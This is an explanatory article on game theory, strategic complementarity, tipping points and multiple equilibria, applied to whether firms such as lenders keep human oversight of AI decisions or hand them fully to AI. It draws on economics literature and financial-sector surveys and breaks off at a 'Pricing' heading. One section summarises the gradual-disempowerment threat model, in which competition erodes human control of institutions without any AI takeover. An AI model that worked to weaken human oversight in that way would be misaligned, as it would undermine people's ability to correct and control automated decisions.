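# Strategic complementarity, tipping points and multiple equilibria in AI decision automation

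## Decision automation, human oversight and why firms watch their rivals

Strategic complementarity in AI decision automation means that a firm gains more from handing its decisions to AI when more of its rivals have already done so. An industry of such firms can settle in either of two stable states. In the oversight equilibrium, people still review decisions, and no firm wants to be the only one to stop. If the industry instead settles in the automated equilibrium, AI decides and any firm that kept paying reviewers would be alone in doing so, which none of them wants. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists first developed it to study prices, production and employment.

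Decision automation here means letting an AI system make and carry out decisions that a person used to make or approve. Human oversight means that people have the time, skill and authority to check, change or stop an automated decision.

### From approving every loan to approving none

An imaginary lender receives 1,000 loan applications a day and uses an AI model to recommend a decision on each. At first a credit officer reads every file and signs the decision, so the officers can stop any bad loan. At twelve minutes a file, this takes 200 hours a day, or about 25 full-time officers. The officers rarely disagree with the model, so the lender lets it issue decisions by itself and has staff check a random 5% afterwards. Two officers can check those 50 files in ten hours of work, but they can mostly just notice when a kind of bad loan keeps recurring. A year later the lender drops the sample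 as well, and staff look at a loan only when a customer complains, so they miss mistakes that customers don't notice. The model may have stayed the same throughout, but staff can no longer stop a bad loan before it is issued.

Real lenders are at various points on this path. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), AI mostly supported human decisions on credit, but banks often automated small retail loans. Its tally covers nine banks' answers on credit scoring. At four the AI supported a decision without making it, at one staff reviewed the AI's decisions by hand, one had no person in the loop, and three gave some other answer. Banks also disagreed about what "human in the loop" means. For some it meant only that an employee could explain a decision to a customer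 who asked. This is not oversight in the sense used here, since that employee may have no power to change anything. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, warn against generalising from so small a sample. Supervisors also chose the banks from among those already using AI for these purposes.

The European Union's AI Act contains a legal version of the same definition. The European Commission's *Article 14* says that the people in charge of a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the duty starts to apply to uses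 of that class. The rule requires oversight in proportion to the risk and does not generally require a person to approve each decision, which leaves room for reviewing only a sample. Having a reviewer on staff does not prove that oversight exists, because an officer who has twenty seconds per file and whose manager counts every override as an error has little real chance to question the system's decisions.

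Human review adds delay as well as wage costs, and customers notice the delay. According to a comparison on slides from GLC Europe, traditional banks take days or weeks to decide on a loan and place human oversight in credit committees, while financial-technology lenders answer within minutes or instantly, and their staff often see only the cases that the system escalates. A bank deciding whether to keep its committee therefore has reason to look at what rival lenders are doing.

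### Best responses and equilibria

Each player in a game has a payoff, which is the value of the outcome to that player. For a lender this is profit after bad loans, fines and reviewers' wages. The gain from automating is the lender's payoff if it automates minus its payoff if it keeps human oversight, given what its rivals do. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff given the others' choices, and a dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every player is making a best response, though all of them might still do better by changing together.

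Some equilibria survive a small disturbance and others do not. Suppose an industry has many lenders, and the gain from automating, in millions a year, is

gain = −4 + 10s,

where *s* is the share of rivals that have automated. With no automated rivals the gain is −4, so every lender keeps its reviewers. With all rivals automated it is +6, so every lender automates. Both are Nash equilibria, and both are stable: if 5% of lenders automate on a whim, the gain is still −3.5, and they do best to go back.

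There is a third equilibrium at *s* = 0.4, where the gain is zero and no lender can improve its position by switching. This equilibrium is unstable. If a few more lenders automate, the gain turns positive and others follow until the whole industry has automated. The reverse happens if a few return to human review. An industry would rarely stay at this point, but it marks the border between the two stable states, so 40% is the tipping threshold in this example.

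### Being hurt by a rival and wanting to follow it

A rival's automation can affect a firm in two ways that people often confuse. It may change the firm's payoff, which makes it an externality, and it may change the firm's incentive to automate. The two firms' choices are strategic complements if the rival's automation raises the firm's gain from automating, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. Teaching slides from Reed College make the same distinction between the effect of others' actions on our utility and their effect on our own actions.

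The tables below give one lender's yearly profit, in millions, when it has a single rival. The rival faces the same figures.

**Harm without strategic complements**

| The lender's choice | Rival keeps oversight | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep oversight | 10 | 5 |
| Automate | 13 | 8 |
| *Gain from automating* | *+3* | *+3* |

Here the rival's automation costs the lender 5 million whether or not the lender automates, perhaps because the rival takes some of its customers. The lender still gains 3 million by automating, so it would automate in any case, and its rival's decision gives it no new reason to do so.

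**Strategic complements without harm**

| The lender's choice | Rival keeps oversight | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep oversight | 10 | 10 |
| Automate | 6 | 16 |
| *Gain from automating* | *−4* | *+6* |

In this case, a credit bureau supplies data in a form that AI can use well, but only if both lenders ask for it. A lender that keeps its reviewers earns 10 million whether or not its rival automates, so the rival's automation does it no harm. Automating would reduce the lender's earnings by 4 million if the rival keeps its reviewers, but increase them by 6 million if the rival also automates. The gain from automating can depend on the rival only if some payoff does. Here, it is the payoff from automating, which is higher when the rival automates too.

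Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, express the distinction in symbols. Let *V*(*eᵢ*, *e*) be the payoff to player *i* from action *eᵢ* when everybody else takes action *e*. There is a spillover, their word for an externality, if *V* changes with *e* (*V₂* ≠ 0). The cross-derivative *V₁₂* can be positive or negative whatever the sign of *V₂*. If it is positive, there is strategic complementarity, which means that a rise in the others' action increases the return to raising one's own.

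Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer introduced the term "strategic complements" in 1985, in a study of firms that compete in more than one market. A firm's move in one market can change its costs in another, and whether the move is profitable depends partly on how competitors in that other market respond. The firms' choices are strategic complements if competitors respond to aggressive play by becoming more aggressive themselves, and strategic substitutes if they become less aggressive.

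Cooper and John applied the idea to theories of unemployment. Several economists had built very different models in which an economy gets stuck at low output, and Cooper and John argued that many of them had the same core. In one example, which they take from John Bryant, output depends on whoever contributes least, so nobody gains by working harder than the rest. Every common level of effort up to some maximum is then an equilibrium, and everybody prefers the higher ones. Cooper and John call it a coordination failure when players stay at a worse equilibrium because none of them, acting alone, has a reason to leave it.

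They also showed how complementarity magnifies small changes. Suppose each lender automates another five percentage points of its loans whenever the others automate another ten, so that its reaction slope is 0.5. If AI becomes cheaper, each lender automates four more points even before the others change. Each then adds two points in response to the others' four, then one more, and so on, for a total of eight, which is 4/(1 − 0.5). With a slope above one, each round would be larger than the last, and the starting point would be unstable. Complementarity is therefore necessary but not sufficient for several equilibria in their symmetric game, because the slope must also reach at least one somewhere. Lattice theory, the mathematics of ordered sets, extends the analysis to a much wider class of games.

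### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

The lenders in the table of harm without complements are in a prisoner's dilemma. Automating is each lender's dominant strategy, so the only equilibrium is for both to automate. Each then earns 8 million, although each would earn 10 million if both kept their reviewers.

Suppose that, in the example of the lenders with the shared data supply, a rival's automation also costs a lender 8 million in lost customers, whether or not that lender automates.

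**A coordination game**

| The lender's choice | Rival keeps oversight | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep oversight | 10 | 2 |
| Automate | 6 | 8 |
| *Gain from automating* | *−4* | *+6* |

The gains from automating are the same as before, so the lenders behave as before. The game has two stable equilibria, one in which both keep oversight and one in which both automate. The added harm changes only their ranking, because it cuts each lender's payoff when both automate from 16 to 8, below the 10 each earns when both keep oversight. This is consistent with Cooper and John's general result that players prefer the equilibrium with the lower action, here less automation, when spillovers are negative.

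Both games can leave an industry earning 8 when it could earn 10, but the remedies differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to keep reviewers is unreliable because each lender gains 3 million by breaking it. Lenders will keep their reviewers only if there is a lasting penalty for automating, or a lasting subsidy for keeping reviewers, of more than 3 million. In the coordination game, a lender that trusts its rival to keep reviewers would lose 4 million by automating, so it needs no penalty or subsidy to keep its own. Even after both have automated, a penalty of more than 6 million for automating would lead them to reinstate reviewers, and the authorities could then lift it. Because temporary incentives can have lasting effects in this game, the oversight equilibrium is also fragile, and a temporary subsidy to automation of more than 4 million could end it permanently.

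An outsider who sees two automated lenders cannot tell which game they are playing. To tell, the outsider would need to know what a lender would gain by automating while its rival still kept human reviewers, and nobody can observe that directly once both have automated.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system seizes power and nobody misuses one. Economies and states serve human interests, the paper argues, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions have always needed human labour and thought. If AI becomes a more competitive substitute for that labour and thought, each organisation has its own reasons to use fewer people, which weakens the dependence that protected human interests.

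Kulveit and colleagues base much of their argument on competition between firms. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage against companies that give it up, and might fail. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which leaves fewer people able to do the work and makes the replacement more likely.

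The argument clearly describes one column of a payoff table, where rivals have already dropped oversight. A firm that keeps oversight is then worse off, both in the prisoner's dilemma above (5 against 8) and in the coordination game (2 against 8). The argument does not address what a firm gains by dropping oversight first, so it does not settle whether an industry could keep oversight if firms expected each other to do so. It is also a forecast from incentives, without an estimate of how large the disadvantage would be.

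People in finance report some pressure of this kind. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, convene a consortium on AI whose members come mostly from banks, technology firms and universities. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), participants at its February 2026 meeting heard that firms were spending quickly because they saw an advantage in moving first. Others doubted that speed matters as much in finance as in technology, and thought good data mattered more. Members also noted that pressure to adopt quickly may leave smaller firms struggling to build controls in time. None of this establishes complementarity. An advantage that goes only to the first mover if anything suggests strategic substitutes, because automation is then most profitable while few rivals have it.

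### Adoption is not the removal of oversight

A firm can use a great deal of AI and still have people decide. The clearest recent figures come from a survey by the two British authorities, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports. The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as give advice:

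| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any agents deployed | 80% |
| Agents that support human decisions | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents that start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades alone, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*.

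The 2% figure may understate the extent of decision automation, because 46% of the firms had an agent that acts within predefined rules, and such an agent may already be making decisions that an employee used to make. The figures also don't show a trend. In the 2024 round, which The Stack covered, 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous, whereas the 2026 figure is a share of firms. The data are also self-reported, and the practices firms describe do not always amount to oversight. According to DIGIT, 94% had firm-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. A reviewer who does not understand a system is poorly placed to overrule it, and just 24% of firms said they understood their outside suppliers' systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances.

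Most other data are even less relevant to the question. Much of the British government's survey of businesses, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), covers how many firms use AI, how many of their staff use it, how often, and at what cost. In most economic models, including those in which automation is a dominant strategy, firms likewise choose whether to adopt AI or how much work to give it. These can be read as models of oversight only by also assuming that human reviewers leave when a firm adopts AI. That sometimes happens, but a lender that buys AI to summarise applications for its credit officers also counts as an adopter, and its officers may then have more time for each decision.

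## How supermodular games produce more than one equilibrium

Nine identical firms each choose between keeping human oversight and automating their decisions. Let *n* be the number of a firm's eight rivals that have automated. In invented units of profit, the firm earns 10 − 1.5*n* if it keeps oversight and 7 − 0.5*n* if it automates. Its gain from automating is therefore

(7 − 0.5*n*) − (10 − 1.5*n*) = *n* − 3.

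| Automated rivals (*n*) | Profit with oversight | Profit if automated | Gain from automating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| 8 | −2 | 3 | +5 |

If all nine firms keep oversight, each earns 10, and a firm that automated alone would earn only 7. If all nine automate, each earns 3, and a firm that returned to human review alone would lose 2. Both states are equilibria, and the tipping threshold between them is three automated rivals out of eight, or 37.5%. Each rival that automates reduces the earnings of a firm with reviewers by 1.5 and those of a firm without them by only 0.5, so it raises the gain from automating by 1.

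### Increasing differences

Write 0 for keeping oversight and 1 for automating, and let *x* and *y* be two lists of what firm *i*'s rivals do. The firm's payoff *πᵢ* has increasing differences if

*πᵢ*(1, *y*) − *πᵢ*(0, *y*) ≥ *πᵢ*(1, *x*) − *πᵢ*(0, *x*)

whenever every rival that automates in *x* also automates in *y*. In words, the gain from automating never falls when more rivals automate. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Social Reinforcement*, use a stricter version, in which the gain must rise by at least some fixed amount each time another player switches to 1. The nine firms meet this too, with an amount of 1.

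A firm may also choose a degree of automation, such as the share *aᵢ* of its decisions that it leaves to AI. If its payoff is smooth, increasing differences then means that

∂²*πᵢ* / ∂*aᵢ*∂*aⱼ* ≥ 0 for every rival *j*.

This is Cooper and John's condition on the cross-derivative, applied to each rival separately and with zero allowed.

A game with ordered actions is supermodular if every player's payoff has increasing differences and, where an action has several parts, those parts reinforce one another. For example, if a lender chooses both how many loans to automate and how much to spend on data, the game can be supermodular only if spending more on data never reduces the gain from automating more loans. The full definition adds technical conditions that ensure best responses exist, which a game with a few players and a few ordered actions meets automatically.

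The definition of a supermodular game does not require diminishing returns. This suits the study of automation, because a lender that automates half its loans may have to pay for both an AI system and a full credit department, and so do worse than if it automated all of them or none. Many standard proofs that an equilibrium exists do not allow such payoffs.

### The highest and the lowest equilibrium

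Donald Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) report in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that Topkis proved players' best responses rise with the actions of others, so the game has at least one pure equilibrium, in which each player picks one action for certain. Topkis also showed that there is a highest pure equilibrium, in which every player's action is at least as high as in any other, and a lowest one. Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, found conditions under which the equilibria form a complete lattice, so that any two equilibria have a lowest equilibrium above both and a highest equilibrium below both.

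When players have finitely many actions, there is a short proof that a highest equilibrium exists. Suppose all players start at their highest actions and, in each round, switch to their best responses, choosing the highest if there is a tie. Nobody can move up in the first round, and a fall in rivals' actions never gives a player a reason to move up, so actions can only fall or stay the same. They eventually stop changing, at which point the players are in an equilibrium. This equilibrium is the highest because, as long as all players are at or above their actions in some other equilibrium, their best responses are too, so the process cannot pass below it. Starting from the lowest actions and choosing the lowest best response in a tie, the same process leads up to the lowest equilibrium.

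Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem also applies when players have infinitely many actions. A fixed point of a function *f* is a value *x* with *f*(*x*) = *x*, and a set of choices is an equilibrium if it is a fixed point of the players' best responses. The theorem states that a function that never decreases and maps a complete lattice into itself has a fixed point, and that the largest fixed point is the least upper bound of all *x* with *f*(*x*) ≥ *x*. On a graph with both axes running from 0 to 1, such a function starts on or above the 45-degree line and ends on or below it. It can jump up but not down, so it must meet the line somewhere.

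Milgrom and Roberts used the theorem to show what happens when outside conditions change. Suppose that a parameter, such as a subsidy, makes higher actions more profitable. Best responses then rise, more values satisfy *f*(*x*) ≥ *x*, and the largest of them cannot fall. The highest equilibrium therefore rises or stays where it is, and so does the lowest. If each of the nine firms receives a subsidy *t* for automating, its gain becomes *n* − 3 + *t*:

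| Subsidy for automating | Lowest equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below −5 (a penalty of more than 5) | All keep oversight | All keep oversight |
| From −5 to 3 | All keep oversight | All automate |
| Above 3 | All automate | All automate |

Most modest subsidies leave the equilibria unchanged, but once the subsidy is large enough, one equilibrium disappears. The result covers only the equilibria with the least and most automation, and it doesn't determine which of them the industry is in. But according to *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024), if the industry starts at an equilibrium and the subsidy rises, firms that keep switching to their best responses will end up with at least as much automation as before.

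Milgrom and Roberts considered a large family of learning processes, from responding to rivals' last move to updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. In each of them, play eventually settles between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. If the two coincide, every such process leads to that equilibrium. For the nine firms, the result excludes nothing, because the lowest equilibrium is no automation at all and the highest is complete automation. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that this can happen. Supermodularity makes it easy to find the lowest and highest equilibria, but predicting which one an industry will reach takes further assumptions about its history or its firms' expectations.

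### Why a half-automated industry does not last

Suppose that *k* of the nine firms have automated, with *k* between 1 and 8. An automated firm has *k* − 1 automated rivals and is content only if *k* − 1 is at least 3, which means *k* is at least 4. A firm with reviewers has *k* automated rivals and is content only if *k* is at most 3. No number satisfies both conditions, so in any divided industry at least one group wants to switch. If three firms have automated, those three want to bring back their reviewers. If a fourth automates, the other five want to automate too.

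More generally, Vives and Vravosinos note that identical players all take the same action in every pure equilibrium if they choose from a simple ranked list of actions and the complementarity is strict.

Firms could also choose at random. If each automates with probability 3/8, a firm expects 8 × 3/8 = 3 automated rivals and an expected gain of zero, so it is willing to choose at random too. But if the probability rises to 0.40, the expected gain becomes +0.2 and every firm strictly prefers to automate, while at 0.35 it is −0.2 and every firm strictly prefers oversight. Federico Echenique and Aaron Edlin proved in 2004 that in strictly supermodular games, an equilibrium in which two or more players randomise is generally unstable under many kinds of learning. Vives and Vravosinos give this as their reason for considering only pure equilibria.

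The order in which firms move can decide where a divided industry ends up. If the payoff from automating were 0.5 higher, the gain from automating would be *n* − 2.5. Suppose three of the nine firms have automated. Each of the three has two automated rivals and wants to go back, while each of the other six has three automated rivals and wants to automate. The first firm to switch decides the outcome, because every other firm then prefers the option that firm chose.

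Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives a way to find the lowest and highest equilibria that this process can reach from any starting point in games with two actions. To reach the lowest, only the firms that want to move down do so, until none is left, and then firms move up. The opposite order leads to the highest. Neary also proves that the lowest and highest reachable equilibria can only move closer together as firms respond. Once a best response puts an equilibrium out of reach, later best responses cannot bring it back.

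Partial automation can be stable if firms watch only some of their rivals. In Neary's example, six players sit on a network, and each wants to take the higher action if more than 60% of its direct neighbours do. Player 2 has three neighbours, players 3, 4 and 6. Player 4 is also linked to player 5, and player 6 to player 1. The game has four equilibria: everyone takes the low action, everyone takes the high action, only players 2, 3, 4 and 5 take the high action, or only players 1, 2, 3 and 6 do. Neither of the last two is higher than the other. In a banking market divided by region or by type of loan, one cluster of lenders could likewise remain automated while another keeps its reviewers.

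### How steep the reaction must be

Complementarity alone does not produce two equilibria. If each of the nine firms gained *n* + 1 from automating, the gain would still rise with every rival that automated, but each firm would automate even if no rival did, so automating would be a dominant strategy.

With a continuous choice the requirement is stricter. Let each firm choose the share *aᵢ* of its decisions to automate, let *a* be the average share among its rivals, and let its profit be

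*aᵢ* · *b*(*a*) − *c* · *aᵢ*²/2, where *b*(*a*) = 3*a*² − 2*a*³.

Here *b*(*a*) is the benefit per unit of automation, which rises with rivals' automation, and *c* measures how fast costs grow as the firm moves on to decisions that are harder to automate. Profit is highest where the extra benefit equals the extra cost, at *aᵢ* = *b*(*a*)/*c*. This best response forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against *a*, flat near 0, steepest at one half, and flat again near 1. Firms are in equilibrium where the curve meets the 45-degree line, because there each firm's best response equals the other firms' level of automation.

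| Cost parameter *c* | Steepest slope of the curve | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| 1.25 | 1.2 | 0 only |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 only |

The game is supermodular in all three rows, but it has more than one equilibrium only where automation is cheapest. With *c* = 1, the equilibrium at 50% is unstable. If firms start by automating 40% of decisions, their successive best responses are 35%, 28% and 20%, and continue to fall towards zero. If they start at 60%, their best responses rise towards 100%.

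When rivals automate slightly more, a firm's marginal profit from its own automation rises at the rate *V₁₂*, the cross-derivative in Cooper and John's notation. The firm then automates more until diminishing returns, measured by *V₁₁* < 0, cancel that rise. The reaction slope is therefore −*V₁₂*/*V₁₁*. Strong complementarity can still give a shallow slope if each further decision is much harder to automate than the last.

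Unless the curve runs along the 45-degree line itself, there can be several equilibria only if its slope exceeds one somewhere. Between two points where the curve meets the line, both rise by the same amount, so the curve's average slope is one and it must be steeper than the line in some places and shallower in others. A slope above one is not always enough. In the middle row of the table, the slope reaches 1.2, but the steep part of the curve lies entirely below the line. Cooper and John show that a slope above one at an equilibrium is enough. The curve crosses the line from below there, and because it begins on or above the line and ends on or below it, it must also meet the line on each side of that equilibrium.

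These conditions concern equilibria in which all firms act alike. Two lenders whose choices are strategic substitutes can have several equilibria in which they act differently. Suppose that each gains 2 by automating if the other keeps oversight, but loses 3 by automating if the other has automated. There are then two pure equilibria, one for each lender that could automate while the other keeps oversight. The lattice results still apply if one lender's actions are ranked in reverse, so that oversight is its "higher" action. Vives and Vravosinos describe this method for two-player games. An observer who finds two similar markets in different states therefore cannot conclude that firms want to copy each other.

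### Differences among firms

In the game with nine identical firms, all of them have the same threshold, so the industry's total response jumps from zero to nine as the number of automated rivals passes three. Suppose instead that the firms' thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 3, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5. The average is still three, and each firm's gain is *n* minus its own threshold. The three firms with negative thresholds automate whatever the others do. The firm at 0.5 then has three automated rivals, so it automates too. That gives the firm at 3 four automated rivals, and it also automates. The firm at 5.5 has only five automated rivals, so the process stops with five firms automated.

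Starting from complete automation leads to the same result. The firm at 8.5 returns to oversight even if all eight rivals have automated. The firm at 7.5 then has only seven automated rivals and also returns, followed by the firms at 6.5 and 5.5. The industry has a single equilibrium, with five firms automated and four not, and the differences among firms have removed both original equilibria. With smaller differences, such as thresholds running from 1 to 5 in steps of one half, both would survive because no firm would automate alone or return to oversight alone.

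Ciccone and Costain (2004), in *On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities*, give a formula for the slope of the total response when firms have two actions. Suppose that firms differ in some trait *z*, such as the cost of an AI system, and that when a share *m* of firms is expected to automate, those with *z* below a cutoff *Z*(*m*) want to. The slope at *m* is then

*f*(*Z*(*m*)) · *Z*′(*m*),

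where *f* is the density of firms with that trait. *Z*′(*m*) measures how strongly rivals' choices move the cutoff, and *f* measures how many firms are close enough to the cutoff to change their minds. Even weak complementarity can produce a steep response if many firms are nearly identical.

A large industry has three equilibria if each firm automates once a threshold share of its rivals has done so, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 20% and 60%. The share of firms choosing to automate is zero until 20% of rivals have automated, then rises with a slope of 1/0.4 = 2.5, and stays at 100% from 60% onwards. This response curve meets the 45-degree line at the three equilibria, which are 0, one third and 100%. If the thresholds are instead spread evenly from −30% to 110%, their average is still 40%, but some firms always automate and some never do. The slope falls to 1/1.4, or about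 0.71, and the only equilibrium has 75% of firms automated.

In *Ruling out multiplicity and indeterminacy*, Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann (2000) studied a model in which workers choose between two sectors and found that enough variation in individual productivity leaves only one equilibrium. They argue that economists therefore overstate the importance of multiple equilibria when they assume that everyone is alike. Ciccone and Costain reply that this result depends largely on the choice being all-or-nothing. When people choose how much to do, variation can just as well steepen the total response as flatten it.

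The smooth model above illustrates this point. If every firm has *c* = 1.25, the only equilibrium is zero automation. If half the firms have *c* = 0.8 and the other half have *c* = 1.7, the average cost is unchanged, but two new equilibria appear, a stable one with about 75% of decisions automated and an unstable one with about 61%. This happens because the lower-cost firms respond strongly enough to outweigh the higher-cost firms' weaker response.

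Whether differences among firms make two stable states less likely therefore depends partly on how firms give up oversight. If a lender either has a credit committee or doesn't, variation in size, customers and regulation makes two equilibria less likely. If lenders can remove review from one kind of loan at a time, that variation could make two equilibria more or less likely. The nine-firm example has identical firms and an all-or-nothing choice, the conditions most favourable to tipping, so it shows that two equilibria are possible, but not that they are likely.

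### Which equilibrium firms prefer

All nine firms prefer the oversight equilibrium, where they earn 10 instead of 3, because the spillovers are negative. If a firm in the automated equilibrium stayed automated while its rivals restored their reviewers, its profit would rise from 3 to 7. Switching to its best response would then raise its profit to 10. Milgrom and Roberts extend Cooper and John's ranking for negative spillovers to supermodular games in general. With positive spillovers, the argument reverses and all players prefer the highest equilibrium.

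In Heal and Kunreuther's example of the positive kind, each of ten players can choose 0 and earn 4, or choose 1 and earn 1 for each other player who also chooses 1. Each player earns 4 if everyone chooses 0, and 9 if everyone chooses 1. It takes five players switching to 1 to move the group from the low equilibrium to the high one. The literature calls such a set of players a tipping set.

Supermodularity by itself ranks neither equilibrium above the other. As with the two lenders' lost customers, adding the same multiple of *n* to both of a firm's payoffs leaves behaviour unchanged but can change the ranking:

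| Added to both payoffs | Profit with oversight | Profit if automated | Each firm's profit when all keep oversight | Each firm's profit when all automate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 1.5*n* | 7 − 0.5*n* | 10 | 3 |
| 0.6*n* | 10 − 0.9*n* | 7 + 0.1*n* | 10 | 7.8 |
| *n* | 10 − 0.5*n* | 7 + 0.5*n* | 10 | 11 |
| 2*n* | 10 + 0.5*n* | 7 + 1.5*n* | 10 | 19 |

In the two middle rows, a rival's automation hurts firms that keep oversight and helps firms that have automated. Firms prefer the oversight equilibrium in one row and the automation equilibrium in the other, because when spillovers have mixed signs, the ranking depends on their size. The ranking does not determine which equilibrium the industry reaches, since both are stable in every row. A separate criterion, risk dominance, compares how safe each action is for a firm that does not know what its rivals will do, and it can favour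 the equilibrium with the lower payoff.

Players may also disagree about which equilibrium is best. Milgrom and Roberts show that if higher actions by others help some players and hurt the rest, the equilibrium one group likes best is the one the other likes least. In technology adoption games, for example, players poorly served by the old technology prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption of the new one, and players well served by the old technology prefer the equilibrium with the least.

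The comparison also leaves out anyone who is not a player. A borrower who can no longer ask a person to reconsider a refusal has no payoff in the nine-firm game. With the figures in the last row, every firm would prefer the automated equilibrium, but borrowers could still be worse off in it.

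## Why a rival's automation can raise a firm's own gain from automating

In the nine-firm example, automation is a strategic complement because it hurts rivals with reviewers more than rivals without them. In a real industry, something has to cause such a gap. Rivals' automation might create one by changing how fast a firm has to answer, what it can charge, how many files it receives, whom it can hire, whom its board blames, or what it knows about AI. It might also reduce the demand that all firms share, if the workers it replaces buy less, but analyzing that effect requires a model of the whole economy.

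### Speed

A lender that waits for a credit officer to decide loses customers to lenders that answer at once. This is a reason to automate, but it does not by itself make automation a strategic complement. Suppose ten lenders compete for 1,000 borrowers a day, and each borrower takes the first offer, choosing at random among equally fast lenders.

| Rivals that answer instantly | Borrowers won if slow | Borrowers won if instant | Gain from answering instantly |
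|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 9 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Each rival that speeds up reduces a lender's gain from doing the same, so the lenders' choices are strategic substitutes. The first fast rival takes all the borrowers a slow lender can lose to speed, and further fast rivals only split those borrowers among more lenders. If instant decisions cost as much as the profit on 150 borrowers, six lenders automate and four stay slow.

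Speed produces complementarity only if slow firms keep losing more than fast ones as the number of fast firms grows. Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2011), in *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, found conditions under which this happens in securities markets. In their model, many financial institutions can each pay a fixed cost to become fast. The asset they trade has either a high or a low value. Each institution also has its own reasons to hold or sell the asset, such as tax or regulation, so a trade can benefit both sides. Fast institutions learn the asset's value before they trade and find trading opportunities more often.

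A slow institution therefore risks selling to someone who already knows the asset is worth more, a problem economists call adverse selection. The risk grows as more institutions become fast, and some slow ones may stop trading. Fast institutions' profits fall too, but if slow institutions' profits fall by more, the gain from becoming fast rises.

The invented figures below show how the same kind of harm can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to adopt the technology. The share of fast institutions is *α*, and their profits are net of the technology's cost.

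| | Slow profit | Fast profit | Gain from being fast | Stable equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow profits fall faster | 10 − 9*α* | 7 − 4*α* | −3 + 5*α* | None fast, or all fast |
| Fast profits fall faster | 10 − 4*α* | 13 − 9*α* | 3 − 5*α* | 60% fast |

In the first row, each institution earns 10 if none is fast and 3 if all are. Every institution would prefer the slow market, but once the others have invested in speed, an institution that stays slow earns only 1.

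Biais and colleagues contrast their result with a 1980 model by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, in which traders decide whether to pay for information. As more traders learn something, the price reflects it more fully, so learning it is worth less. Information is therefore a strategic substitute, and the model has only one equilibrium share of informed traders. In a later version, *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, Biais and colleagues state that investments in speed can be substitutes or complements, and that complements can cause waves of investment in which institutions buy speed just to keep up. The abstract of the published article, Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015), focuses instead on the externality. Institutions invest too much because they ignore the adverse selection they impose on others, which can happen with or without complementarity.

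Measurements of the race for speed among traders also concern the harm. When a price changes on one exchange, traders race to take offers still open at the old price on another before their owners cancel them. Ordinary market data record only the winner, so Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used messages to the London Stock Exchange that include failed attempts. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, their sample covers 2.2 billion messages about the shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in 2015.

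The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move. But races were so common that they cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or 50 pence on every £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, and that ending these races would cut their measure of the cost of liquidity by 17%. Another version of the study, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, reports that a race typically lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The six most successful firms won more than 80% of races.

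Nobody can approve a trade in that time, so a firm competing in these races has to let software decide. Its staff can only set limits in advance and switch the system off. The figures do not show whether the gain from being fast rises with the number of fast rivals. Biais and colleagues suggested checking whether trading desks adopt algorithms more quickly once more desks have them. They also warned that adoption, prices and trading volume all influence one another, so a convincing test needs an outside event that changes adoption alone. Cheaper computers could speed up adoption even if no desk cared what the others did.

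### Pricing

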